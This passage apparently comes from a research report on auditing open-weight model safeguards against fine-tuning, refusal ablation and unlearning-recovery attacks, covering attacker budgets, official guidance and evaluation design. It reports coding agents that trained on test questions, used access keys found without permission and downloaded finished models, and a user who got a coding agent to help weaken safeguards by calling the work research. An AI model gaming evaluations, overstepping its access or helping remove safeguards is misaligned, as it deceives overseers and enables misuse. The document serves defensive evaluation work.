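If an audit assumes that the attacker doesn't know some part of the defence, its result holds only until that secret gets out. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues took a reasonable middle course by publishing their filtering code and models but not the dataset of documents that the filter removed. An auditor could assume that the attacker knows the code but lacks those documents. Withholding them gives only limited protection, since they came from text that other people can collect too. Where secrecy seems plausible, it is worth running the audit with both an informed and an uninformed attacker to see how much of the protection depends on the secret.

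### Coding agents and skill

An attacker may need skill in machine learning to change the model and skill in the subject to judge its answers. *Fool's Gold* is one of the few papers to measure the effect of subject skill. With 64 samples per request, an attacker who couldn't check any details obtained a fully correct procedure from Qwen3-14B for about 4% of requests. This rose to 16% for someone who could check half of the critical details and to 42% for someone who could check them all.

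Machine-learning skill is becoming easier to replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it raises concerns about highly motivated attackers. But coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) can now do much of the fine-tuning work.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents could do ordinary training when they had to find their own data, write the code and choose the settings. Each agent got a small pretrained model, a test to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one chip. In one example, an agent's first training run was too slow to finish in time. The agent cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, fixed a software error and raised the model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37%. Running the agent cost $4.62,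 and the chip time cost at most about $30.

In March 2026, the best agent scored an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained starting models and 51.1% for versions that the models' developers had trained. The agent had closed 36% of the gap between the two. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), a standard coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2%, closing 66% of the gap. *TrainExplorer*'s own system, which runs several agents together, reached 39.0%, closing 72%.

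Neither study asked agents to remove a safeguard, and all the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. But agents did best on narrow goals with a clear score. One agent trained a model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for the developer's own version. Removing refusals is also a narrow goal, and an attacker can score it automatically.

Devising a new attack is probably harder for agents. *TrainExplorer* found that agents tend to keep adjusting their first idea. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, had a strategy-switching rate of only 9.5%. *TrainExplorer* raised the rate to 37.5%, partly by giving its agents a library of more than 300 research papers. An attacker could similarly give agents the literature on breaking safeguards.

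An agent may also refuse to help. The only evidence on how often this happens is anecdotal. In *omara's Shortform*, a forum user describes getting Claude Code to help weaken an open-weight model's safeguards by presenting the work as research. Auditors could measure this by giving a coding agent and a fixed budget to people with no training in machine learning, and comparing their results with those of specialists.

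The skill entry in an audit should record the person's experience, the agent they used and the date, since the result may not hold for the next agent. Auditors who use agents as attackers need to check that the agents stay within the budget. Rank and colleagues found that some of their agents trained on the test questions, used access keys they had found without permission to use them, and downloaded finished models instead of training their own.

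### One success can serve everyone

Human attackers can also download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer) that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) puts the number of models altered by refusal ablation at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Russinovich found that such versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release.

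These counts don't measure successful attacks, since uploaders choose their own labels and may post several versions of one model. They also mostly concern refusals, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone has restored a subject that a developer had filtered out. Demand is clearly high, however. A June 2026 Hugging Face listing showed about 437,000 downloads for a single altered model.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that refusal ablation has uncertain results on the largest models and can reduce their performance. An auditor should test this, as with any other attack. But if one skilled person finds an altered version that works well, others can use it without that person's skill, training data or knowledge of the safeguard.

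The budget should therefore list two costs, much as smartcard evaluators score finding an attack and repeating it separately. Let F be the cost of the first success, including failed attempts, data and labour, and L the cost of each later use. If n people use the result, the average cost per person is

F / n + L

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that the first attackers spend $30,000 on documents, $40,000 on specialists' time and $4,100 on a search of 40 training runs, so F is $74,100. If they post the altered model and 1,000 people use it, F comes to about $74 per person. Each user also pays L, which might be $3 for an hour on a rented chip.

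A developer needs both figures because F indicates who could break the safeguard first and L indicates who could benefit afterwards. A safeguard that raises F from $100 to $74,100 might delay the first success by months or prevent it, but it does not raise L once someone shares the weights. If the first attackers keep the model to themselves, other groups have to pay F again, though perhaps less if the method is public.

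L isn't always close to zero. If an attack works only with specialist documents in the prompt, every user needs those documents. Very large models also need hardware that may be too expensive for individuals, even when the altered weights are free. A company can remove that obstacle by serving the altered model itself. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards* describes a startup that launched a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, a month after the original came out. For customers of such a service, L would be the price of a query.

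## Whose resources the budget should match

Fine-tuning attacks can cost $5 or $1 million, and an auditor has to decide how far up that range to test. One paper on harmful fine-tuning used an attack that made a single pass over 10,000 examples. On an internet forum in 2024, a commenter called that a tiny budget compared with pretraining. The commenter suggested that an open-source community that wants models without refusals could spend at least $1 million, maybe much more, and that China or a large terrorist group could spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. A co-author of the paper agreed that its attacks were very small and said that researchers still had to work out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it.

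The $1 million budget is a guess at what a group of hobbyists could raise, while the percentage budgets depend on what the model cost to train, so the two can conflict. If a model cost $5 million to train, a state's 10% budget would be only $500,000, half the hobbyists' budget.

### Matching a class of attackers

The most direct rule is to name the people the safeguard should stop and give the auditor the resources those people have. RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of attacker in 2024 to help AI companies decide how well to guard unreleased weights against theft. The last column of the table shows how many Deep Ignorance attacks the same money would buy at $100 each.

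| Level | Attackers | People and time | Spending, up to | Training runs at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days | $1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders | ten people, several months | $1 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading state agencies | a hundred people, a year | $10 million | 100,000 |
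| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a thousand people, years | $1 billion | 10 million |

RAND's levels need some adapting, because they describe attackers who first have to break into a company. Attack infrastructure, insiders and a state's legal protection help with a break-in, but not with fine-tuning a model that is already on the attacker's own computer. People who are good at breaking into networks may also know little about training models or virology. The money, time and number of people at each level carry over better. An amateur can spend the whole $1,000 on training, and a level 3 group could pretrain the Deep Ignorance model from scratch 21 times.

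Security also keeps weaker attackers away from unreleased weights. If a company can keep out attackers at levels 1 to 3, a test of what thieves might do with the model can start at level 4. After a public release, attackers at all five levels have the weights on the same day, and amateurs can later download whatever a stronger group shares. This is a good reason for the forum's figure of $1 million for hobbyists, a thousand times RAND's figure for an amateur.

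A result for a named class of attacker is easy to use, since it tells the developer who could break the safeguard. But the choice of class can determine the result in advance. A developer who assumes that attackers can't fine-tune a model doesn't have to test fine-tuning. Auditors can limit this problem by starting at level 1 and reporting the result at every level they can afford. Levels 1 and 2 together cost at most $11,000.

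### What official guidance asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts the matching rule. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. When signatories test a model for dangerous abilities, their methods must at least match what the relevant misusers could do to bring those abilities out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practice of eight AI companies with this requirement, lists fine-tuning among the methods it covers. The Code also requires signatories to test whether safeguards hold under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning as an example of such pressure.

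The Code leaves most of the numbers to the developer, who writes the risk scenarios and so decides which misusers are relevant. It is more specific about testers, who need enough computing for long runs and repeats, and it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Its rules on guarding weights also precisely describe one type of attacker, a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This is almost exactly RAND's third level. Those rules stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, but an auditor could still use the description.

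American guidance puts more emphasis on what to do when testers can't match the attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025) is a set of voluntary guidelines. It recommends that developers compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or dividing a complex task into easier pieces. The testers should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. Developers should then allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the results.

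This approach seems more practical, since the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time or niche expertise. An auditor with $10,000 can't match the spending of a group with $1 million, but can give testers documents that would take the group months to collect, and report how much less compute the test used than the group could use.

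### A share of the training compute

Auditors can set the budget as a fraction of pretraining compute, such as 1%, without assuming who the attackers are, and the budget then grows with the model. The natural upper limit is 100%, because an attacker with that much compute could train a comparable model without the safeguard.

For a Deep Ignorance model, 1% of pretraining compute is about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 18 times the compute used in the 10,000-step attack. That much compute would cost about $1,800 at the attack's efficiency. But 1% of the pretraining bill is $470, because the pretraining cluster used its chips about four times as efficiently. The auditor therefore has to say whether the percentage refers to FLOP or to money. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% of the bill is $1 million.

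Inkling lies between the two. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. One per cent of that is nearly five times the compute used to pretrain a Deep Ignorance model. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost roughly $230,000 at the efficiency of the Deep Ignorance pretraining run, or $900,000 at that of the attack. Training Inkling on the 305 million tokens used in the Deep Ignorance attack, however, would take only 0.0007% of its pretraining compute, compared with 0.055% for the Deep Ignorance model.

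An attacker's resources don't depend on how long the developer trained, so a budget set as a percentage of pretraining compute can be far too small for a small model and more than most people have for a large one. The rule also doesn't account for how much data the attacker has. One per cent of the Deep Ignorance pretraining is 5.5 billion tokens, enough to train on the same 24,453 papers 36 times. Most of that compute would probably be wasted unless the attacker found more documents.

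A minimum and a maximum would fix the problem with money, though not the one with data. If P is the cost of pretraining, s the share and b the least that a serious attacker could spend, the budget is

B = the smaller of P and max(b, s × P)

With b at $1 million and s at 1%, the minimum applies to every model that cost less than $100 million. That minimum would exceed the price of pretraining a Deep Ignorance model, so the budget is the maximum, $47,000. The maximum assumes that the attacker could pretrain a model, which many couldn't.

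The co-author in the forum exchange accepted that defences can't stop anyone able to train a model from scratch, but considered them worthwhile against attackers with any smaller budget. Defences might be especially valuable if governments learned to trace large training runs. Attackers would then risk discovery by training a new model, and if a safeguard made fine-tuning almost as expensive as that, they would have no cheap way around the controls.

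### The developer's own best attack

A developer can also avoid guessing about attackers by running the strongest attack it can on its own model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It used its most effective internal reinforcement learning methods to find out how dangerous the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of a capable attacker.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% with little tuning, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. OpenAI then trained it in specific areas of risk. The biology training used biology questions and taught the model to search the web while answering. The cybersecurity training used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and gave the model access to a command line.

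OpenAI describes the attacker it simulated as technically expert, with strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but can't build an equivalent model from scratch. The budget describes the simulated attacker, not what OpenAI's own runs cost.

OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability.

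- In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and some 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.
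- In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-equipped attacker might manage that offline, but so many attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

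OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology. Refusal training clearly failed in the study, but OpenAI based its case for release on what the model couldn't do even after the attack.

This rule has the advantage that a leading developer has better tools than almost any attacker. But the developer's best effort is not an upper limit on what an attack could achieve. OpenAI lists several reasons its own attack may have fallen short: the training sets were small, the software around the model was basic, and further pretraining on the documents it had removed might have strengthened it. The budget also depends on who the developer is. A university group's best attack on the same model might be much weaker than OpenAI's, and weaker than one a criminal group could pay for. The developer also has an interest in the attack failing, because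 it wants to release the model.

An outside review can help with the last problem. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. One recommendation was to state what OpenAI assumed about the compute, expertise and data of attackers with few resources, and the published paper now has a section that defines its attacker. Readers therefore know roughly what the attacker had, but not the scores at which OpenAI would have classed the model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds for biology internally before the tests, but didn't share them.

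METR also notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's definition allows. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up means no harm, but it would have done the most expensive part of an attacker's work. An auditor who thinks only about criminals and hostile states could overlook such a company.

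### Stopping where another route is cheaper

Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't care which model provides it. An audit could therefore stop at the price of the cheapest other route to the same harm, since a rational attacker would switch to that route before spending more. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of the other routes, the budget is

B = min(c₁, c₂, …)

If the developer has also published the pretrained model, an audit of refusal training could cap the attacker's budget at about $7,700. That is the top of Feng and colleagues' estimate for teaching such a model to follow instructions, which an attacker could do instead of removing the refusals. Similarly, the EU's Code exempts companies from its rules on guarding a model's weights if a more capable model can already be downloaded.

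In practice, developers have applied the idea to the result of an attack more than to its price. Let S(B) be the best score on a dangerous task that an attacker with budget B can get from a model. The added risk, often called marginal risk, is roughly

S(B) for the new model − S(B) for the best existing one

The same budget should go into both sides of the comparison, which is expensive. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss and says it therefore underestimated how dangerous the other open-weight models could become. The comparison with o3 may err the other way. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what people could get by tricking the hosted model. Real attackers would probably get less from o3, so gpt-oss could add more to their options than the comparison suggests.

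Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling in July 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst case, using versions with refusals suppressed. It judged that the model was unlikely to add material risk, but it did not publish the resources it used for fine-tuning, so the value of B in its comparison is unknown.

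Thinking Machines also wrote that matching existing models in dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient". It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible because a new model can make an attack cheaper without being more capable than existing models.

The main objection to measuring added risk is that the baseline rises with each release. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points above the best existing one, too little to detect reliably, and serious danger begins 20 points above today's best. The seventh release would cross that line, even though all seven developers had truthfully reported no clear increase. OpenAI itself warns of this and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well.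 The baseline can also change quickly. OpenAI's comparison in August 2025 included Kimi K2. Less than a year later, Thinking Machines' table of general abilities included the open-weight models Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2.

One remedy is to measure increases from a baseline fixed at a set date, so that small ones add up. The EU's Code does something similar when it lets companies skip some duties for a model about as safe as a reference model. The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through a full risk assessment, which makes it harder to build a long chain of comparisons.

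A fixed baseline could make a developer withhold a model even when anyone can already download its equal, which would deprive users of something while barely hindering attackers. It seems best to use the rising baseline to judge what one release changes, and an absolute limit to judge whether the general direction is acceptable. When setting the budget, an auditor should count only routes that exist now and offer the same level of help as the model being tested. Thousands of models without refusals are free to download, but their availability is little guide to how hard to test a model that can do more than any of them. A hosted model that answers harmful requests today is a weaker reason to stop testing than a downloadable one, since its provider can still fix it.

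### Adding a safety margin

Engineers usually design for more than the load they expect. An aircraft structure must carry 1.5 times the largest load its designers expect in service. An auditor could similarly estimate attackers' resources and test with several times as much. The EU's Code requires a company to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, for later improvements, and for people getting around the safeguards.

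If an auditor applies a margin to each resource separately, the margins multiply. A search of 40 Deep Ignorance runs costs about $4,100. Making each run ten times as long and doing ten times as many runs raises the cost a hundredfold, to about $410,000. It is simpler to apply one margin to the total budget and let the testers decide how to spend it.

The comparison with engineering has an important limit, because an attacker, unlike a load, can look for weak points. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by changing the learning-rate schedule, and running ten times as many steps on the old schedule might never have revealed that weakness. Engineers can also base their margins on long records of how materials fail, but no comparable record exists for language model safeguards.

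An auditor can still use part of the margin on things other than computing, along the lines of the American draft. The auditor could give testers the developer's training code, the list of removed documents or an extra month to study the defence, even if real attackers would probably lack them. This costs little and is more likely to lead to a new method than longer runs. But it makes a success harder to interpret, because the attack might not have worked without the extra help.

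### Setting a date

The safeguards an open-weight model has on the day of release must also withstand future attackers. A budget of "$1,000" therefore needs a date, because in three years the same sum may buy what costs $10,000 or more today.

Suppose that the price of a given attack falls by a factor of g each year, as chips improve and researchers find better methods. An attacker who will have b dollars in T years can then do what costs

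B = b × g^T

today, and the auditor has to test with that amount. If attackers also spend more each year, by a factor w, g × w replaces g. The next table applies the formula to RAND's lowest level, an amateur with $1,000. The rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them.

| Yearly fall in price | Budget to test today for an attack in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
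| 2-fold | $2,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| 3-fold | $3,000 | $27,000 | $243,000 |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |

Turned round, the formula tells a developer how long a safeguard's price will keep a certain attacker out. If removing it costs C today, an attacker with b dollars can afford the attack after

T = log(C / b) / log(g)

years. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to remove would hold off the amateur for 3.3 years at a twofold yearly fall, 2.1 years at a threefold fall and one year at a tenfold fall. It seems fair to say that such a safeguard buys time, and the developer can then ask what defenders would do with two or three years.

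Prices of different resources fall at different rates, so applying one rate to the whole budget is a mistake. The attack in the earlier example costs $74,100 today: $30,000 for documents, $40,000 for specialists and $4,100 for computing. If the price of computing falls to a third each year, AI agents halve the cost of the specialists' work each year, and the price of the documents doesn't change, the attack will cost about $35,000 after three years: $30,000 for documents, $5,000 for specialists and $150 for computing. Documents will then make up 85% of the total. Applying the computing rate to the whole budget would instead mean dividing it by 27, which gives about $2,700. A safeguard that forces attackers to find scarce data may therefore last longer than one that only makes them train for longer, unless someone publishes the data.

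Costs can also drop suddenly. Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, 15 days later. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model uses 12 billion parameters per token, compared with Inkling's 41 billion, so fine-tuning it on the same text takes about 29% as much computing. Its compressed version runs on one high-end chip, compared with four for Inkling's. Inkling-Small still scores slightly higher on a software engineering test (80.2% against 77.6%) and on graduate-level science questions (89.5% against 87.2%). For someone who wanted help with hacking, the cost might have fallen by more than two thirds in two weeks. The saving is less useful to someone who needs rare facts, because Inkling-Small answered 20.6% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 43.9% for Inkling.

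A smooth growth rate would not have predicted that step, and it can't predict when someone will post a new attack or an altered copy of the weights. But the auditor can list the events that would make the result out of date. The EU's Code similarly requires signatories to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also tells developers to consider information that may later become public about how to get around safeguards.

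How far ahead an auditor should look depends on when the safeguard will stop mattering. If the auditor expects other developers to publish equally capable models without the safeguard within two years, testing against a five-year budget is hardly worth the money. But relying on that forecast brings back the problem of the rising baseline, because every developer can excuse a short horizon by pointing to the others. A vaccine programme or a round of software repairs is a better reason to choose a particular date, because the same attack would do less harm afterwards.

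An auditor can combine several of these rules. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, nothing comparable is available without its safeguard, and the developer worries about level 3 groups with $1 million each. With a threefold margin, a two-year horizon and prices that halve each year, the budget is $1 million × 3 × 2², or $12 million. Few auditors could spend that much. An auditor with $500,000 would test only a twenty-fourth of the budget, and the developer would have to decide whether to release the model knowing the size of that gap.

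## Writing the specification

A specification sets out, before an audit starts, what the developer claims about the safeguard, what the attacker gets, and which results would prove the claim wrong. It is complete when a second team could run the same audit from the document alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. They had five people grade the same two model reports with a draft of the list, then clarified its wording. An auditor could test a specification similarly by asking a colleague to write down the training runs it calls for and comparing them with the runs the auditor planned.

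The specification starts with the claim the audit will test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting a usage rule, such as a ban on cyberattacks, as a requirement that the safeguards must meet. The developer should add who the attackers are and what it assumes about them. McCaslin and colleagues also ask which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the testers chose those scores in advance. Otherwise, an auditor who has already seen a model score 43% could easily set the threshold for concern at 45%.

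### Recovered ability and lost ability

The success condition needs a minimum score for the attacked model on the removed subject or behaviour, and a limit on how much general ability the model may lose. *TamperBench*, which searches for the most harmful version of each model, accepts only versions that keep at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU. A model that starts at 59% may fall to 53.1%.

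Raising the limit to 20% let the search find more harmful versions, especially of two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18%, down from 59%, on a test where guessing earns about 10%. It complied with harmful requests but would probably have given poor help. The researchers describe the limit as a practical guard against attacks that only raise the harmfulness score, but concede that some attackers can ignore it. For example, someone who wants a stream of abusive messages doesn't need the model to know chemistry.

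A relative limit on the drop in benchmark score becomes very tight for weak models. *TamperBench* used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points at a score of 59%. A 10% limit at that score is 5.9 points, which is large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. The model protected by TAR started at 18%, so its limit was 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error. For such a model, the auditor needs more questions or a limit in percentage points.

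Part of a drop in score may also come from the format of the answers. The TAR model wrote out the chosen option instead of giving its letter in 22% of its answers, and the automatic marker counted these as wrong. When a language model graded the full answers, the score rose from 18% to 24%. A model protected by another defence, CTRL, kept repeating an answer from the examples in the prompt. Auditors can catch such failures by reading a sample of the answers.

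### Test-taking tricks

Most tests of unlearning use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used three language models to find guessable questions in WMDP-Bio, and each scored between 50% and 55% from the answer options alone. On the questions they set aside as guessable, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 73% and the strictly filtered one 49%, a gap of 24 points, compared with about 8 points on the remaining questions.

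More than half of the gap between these two models on the full test therefore came from the one-third of questions that a model could guess. Filtering also made the models worse at guessing, so the guesses apparently depend on some general familiarity with biology. That would explain why training on falsified biology papers could raise a model's score.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) briefly analyzes the same problem in cybersecurity. An attack raised accuracy on 21 of the WMDP questions, and the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of them. It was the longest in only one of the seven questions where accuracy did not rise. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but the check takes minutes and any auditor can repeat it.

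Fill-in questions, also called cloze questions, guard against such tricks. The Deep Ignorance tests include questions in this format, which scores each answer without showing the model the others. The score is the probability the model assigns to the answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

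One of their attacks shows why the check matters. They optimised a small change to the models' activations on 32 separate questions. The change was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed on the fill-in questions. The team suspects it taught the models a general rule for choosing among options. An auditor with only the multiple-choice test would have reported that the knowledge had come back.

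Fill-in questions also have a weakness, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on them, which leaves little room to tell a strong attack from a weak one. Written answers are closer to real use but need a grader who knows the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used all three formats to test small models trained on data with medical content removed, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Some of the filtered models' written answers were mostly coherent and completely false. It seems sensible to screen many runs with multiple-choice questions, base the success condition on fill-in questions, and have specialists grade written answers from the best run.

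A model can also score too low because the question format is new to it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the missing biology. Both models gained about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score.

### Comparing with the original and with a model that never learned

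A score of 40% after an attack is hard to interpret without two other scores. The original model's score before unlearning shows how much knowledge there was to recover. The reference model from the game for recovering a removed ability never learned the subject, so its score shows how many questions a model can answer without that knowledge. This may be well above the 25% expected from chance.

*SHRED* (2026) tested the common assumption that the knowledge behind WMDP's questions comes from the documents researchers use for unlearning. It searched those documents for the longer words (seven letters or more) in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology answers, although many of the matches were coincidences, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. A model that had never seen the documents could presumably still answer many of the cybersecurity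 questions, so chance accuracy (25%) is the wrong target. If an unlearned model scores well below that reference model, its training may have taught it to avoid correct answers that it still knows.

In that game, the adversary also attacks the reference model, because two models can give similar outputs yet differ in how quickly they relearn removed material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) demonstrates this with small models. Researchers pretrained one model on 2 billion tokens, half of them from the material to be removed, and an "oracle" on only the other half. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs, which it did well. But when they fine-tuned it on the removed material, it relearned the material rapidly. The oracle relearned it more slowly, as did a freshly initialised model trained to copy the oracle.

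For a large model, a reference model of the same size is expensive to train. Pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model on a modest 600 billion tokens would take about 75,000 GPU-hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, or $225,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A developer without such a reference could train two smaller models, one with the subject and one without it, and the auditor would have to state that the comparison involves models of different sizes.

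### Four ways to report the result

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report in a standard form how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs afterward. Auditors can choose from several forms, some of which leave out more than others.

A pass or fail result at a single budget is the easiest to read, but it doesn't distinguish a model that almost failed from one that the attack had no effect on. Whoever chooses the budget can also largely determine the result.

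The smallest budget with which the testers succeeded is more useful to a developer. Rathi and Radford measured this by fine-tuning each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did, using the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, the filtered models needed between 1.5 and 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text before the attack, so its initial score was a misleading guide to how well it would resist fine-tuning.

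The same paper reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for its best filter, meaning that an unfiltered model could have become equally good at predicting medical text with a 7,000th of the pretraining compute. This figure does not measure the resources an attack requires, though it is easy to misread that way. Under attack, the best filter's advantage over RMU was only 13-fold.

If no attack worked, an audit can't report the cost of success, but it can still report a cost curve, which plots the recovered ability and the remaining general ability against the resources spent. Readers can apply their own threshold to the curve and see whether the attack was still making progress when the budget ran out.

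Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, compress such a curve into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here t is the training step and T the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed attack each model for 500 steps and measure both every 100 steps. Because of the integral, a model that resists the attack for 400 steps gets a better score than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They multiply the two before integrating so that a model can't score well by being safe at one point in the attack and capable at another.

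The scores for 11 models range from 0.145 to 0.358. These must be averages per step, because integrals over 500 steps would be between about 70 and 180.

The product of safety and capability doesn't show which of the two is low. A model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 scores 0.32 throughout, and so does one with a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.4. The first is capable and answers 60% of the hazardous questions correctly, while the second does worse than guessing on them and isn't much use for anything else.

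TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model answered only 8.3% of the hazardous questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Presumably it often failed to give a valid answer, which the formula counts as safety.

Small differences in the score are also hard to interpret. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for Llama 3.1 without any special defence. Halving the batch size changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. Each test had only 100 questions. Phi-3-mini scored highest, and it has no special defence against tampering either. The score may be useful for sorting a long list of models, but an audit of one model should publish the curve that the score integrates.

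### A worked example

This example is invented, but its arithmetic is correct. A developer has used unlearning to remove knowledge of a specialist branch of microbiology from a 30-billion-parameter model that it plans to release. The developer also has a research model of the same size that never learned the subject. On a fill-in test, the original model scored 64%, the research model 30% and the release candidate 28%. The release candidate scored 70% on a test of general ability.

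| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A small group with $25,000 for computing and data cannot restore half of the removed knowledge. |
| Access | The attacker has the weights, but no earlier checkpoints or training data. The testers try prompts, control over the start of the answer, edits to the weights, fine-tuning, and combinations. They may not put documents in the prompt, because the claim is about knowledge in the weights. |
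| Compute | Fine-tuning runs use 10 million, 300 million or 10 billion tokens, in steps of 65,536 tokens. |
| Data | A specialist collects 20,000 public papers on the subject (150 million tokens) for $6,000. The testers also have 10 billion tokens of public text on neighbouring subjects, and Wikipedia text as a control. They remove any test questions from all of it. |
| Skill | Two professional machine-learning engineers and one microbiologist work for 20 days with a named coding agent. |
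| Knowledge of the defence | The testers have the unlearning method, code and settings, but not the documents that the developer used for unlearning. |
| Attempts | There are 40 short runs, 20 medium runs and 4 long runs. After a week of studying the defence, the testers write down a range of settings and draw from it at random. Crashed runs count. |
| Success condition | The attacked model scores at least 47% on the fill-in test and at least 63% on the general test. |
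| Stopping rule | The testers finish all the runs of one length before starting longer ones, even after a success. They stop after the long runs or on day 20, and report how much the last doubling of training added. |

The threshold of 47% is halfway between the scores of the research model and the original. The floor of 63% allows a relative loss of 10%. The testers use 600 of the 1,200 secret fill-in questions to choose the best run and the other 600 to measure it, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

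The number of tokens determines the price. A medium run, for example, takes 6 × 30 billion × 300 million = 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The prices assume 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and $3 per GPU-hour. Deep Ignorance achieved a similar speed in pretraining, but its fine-tuning attack ran more slowly, and at that speed every run would cost nearly four times as much.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
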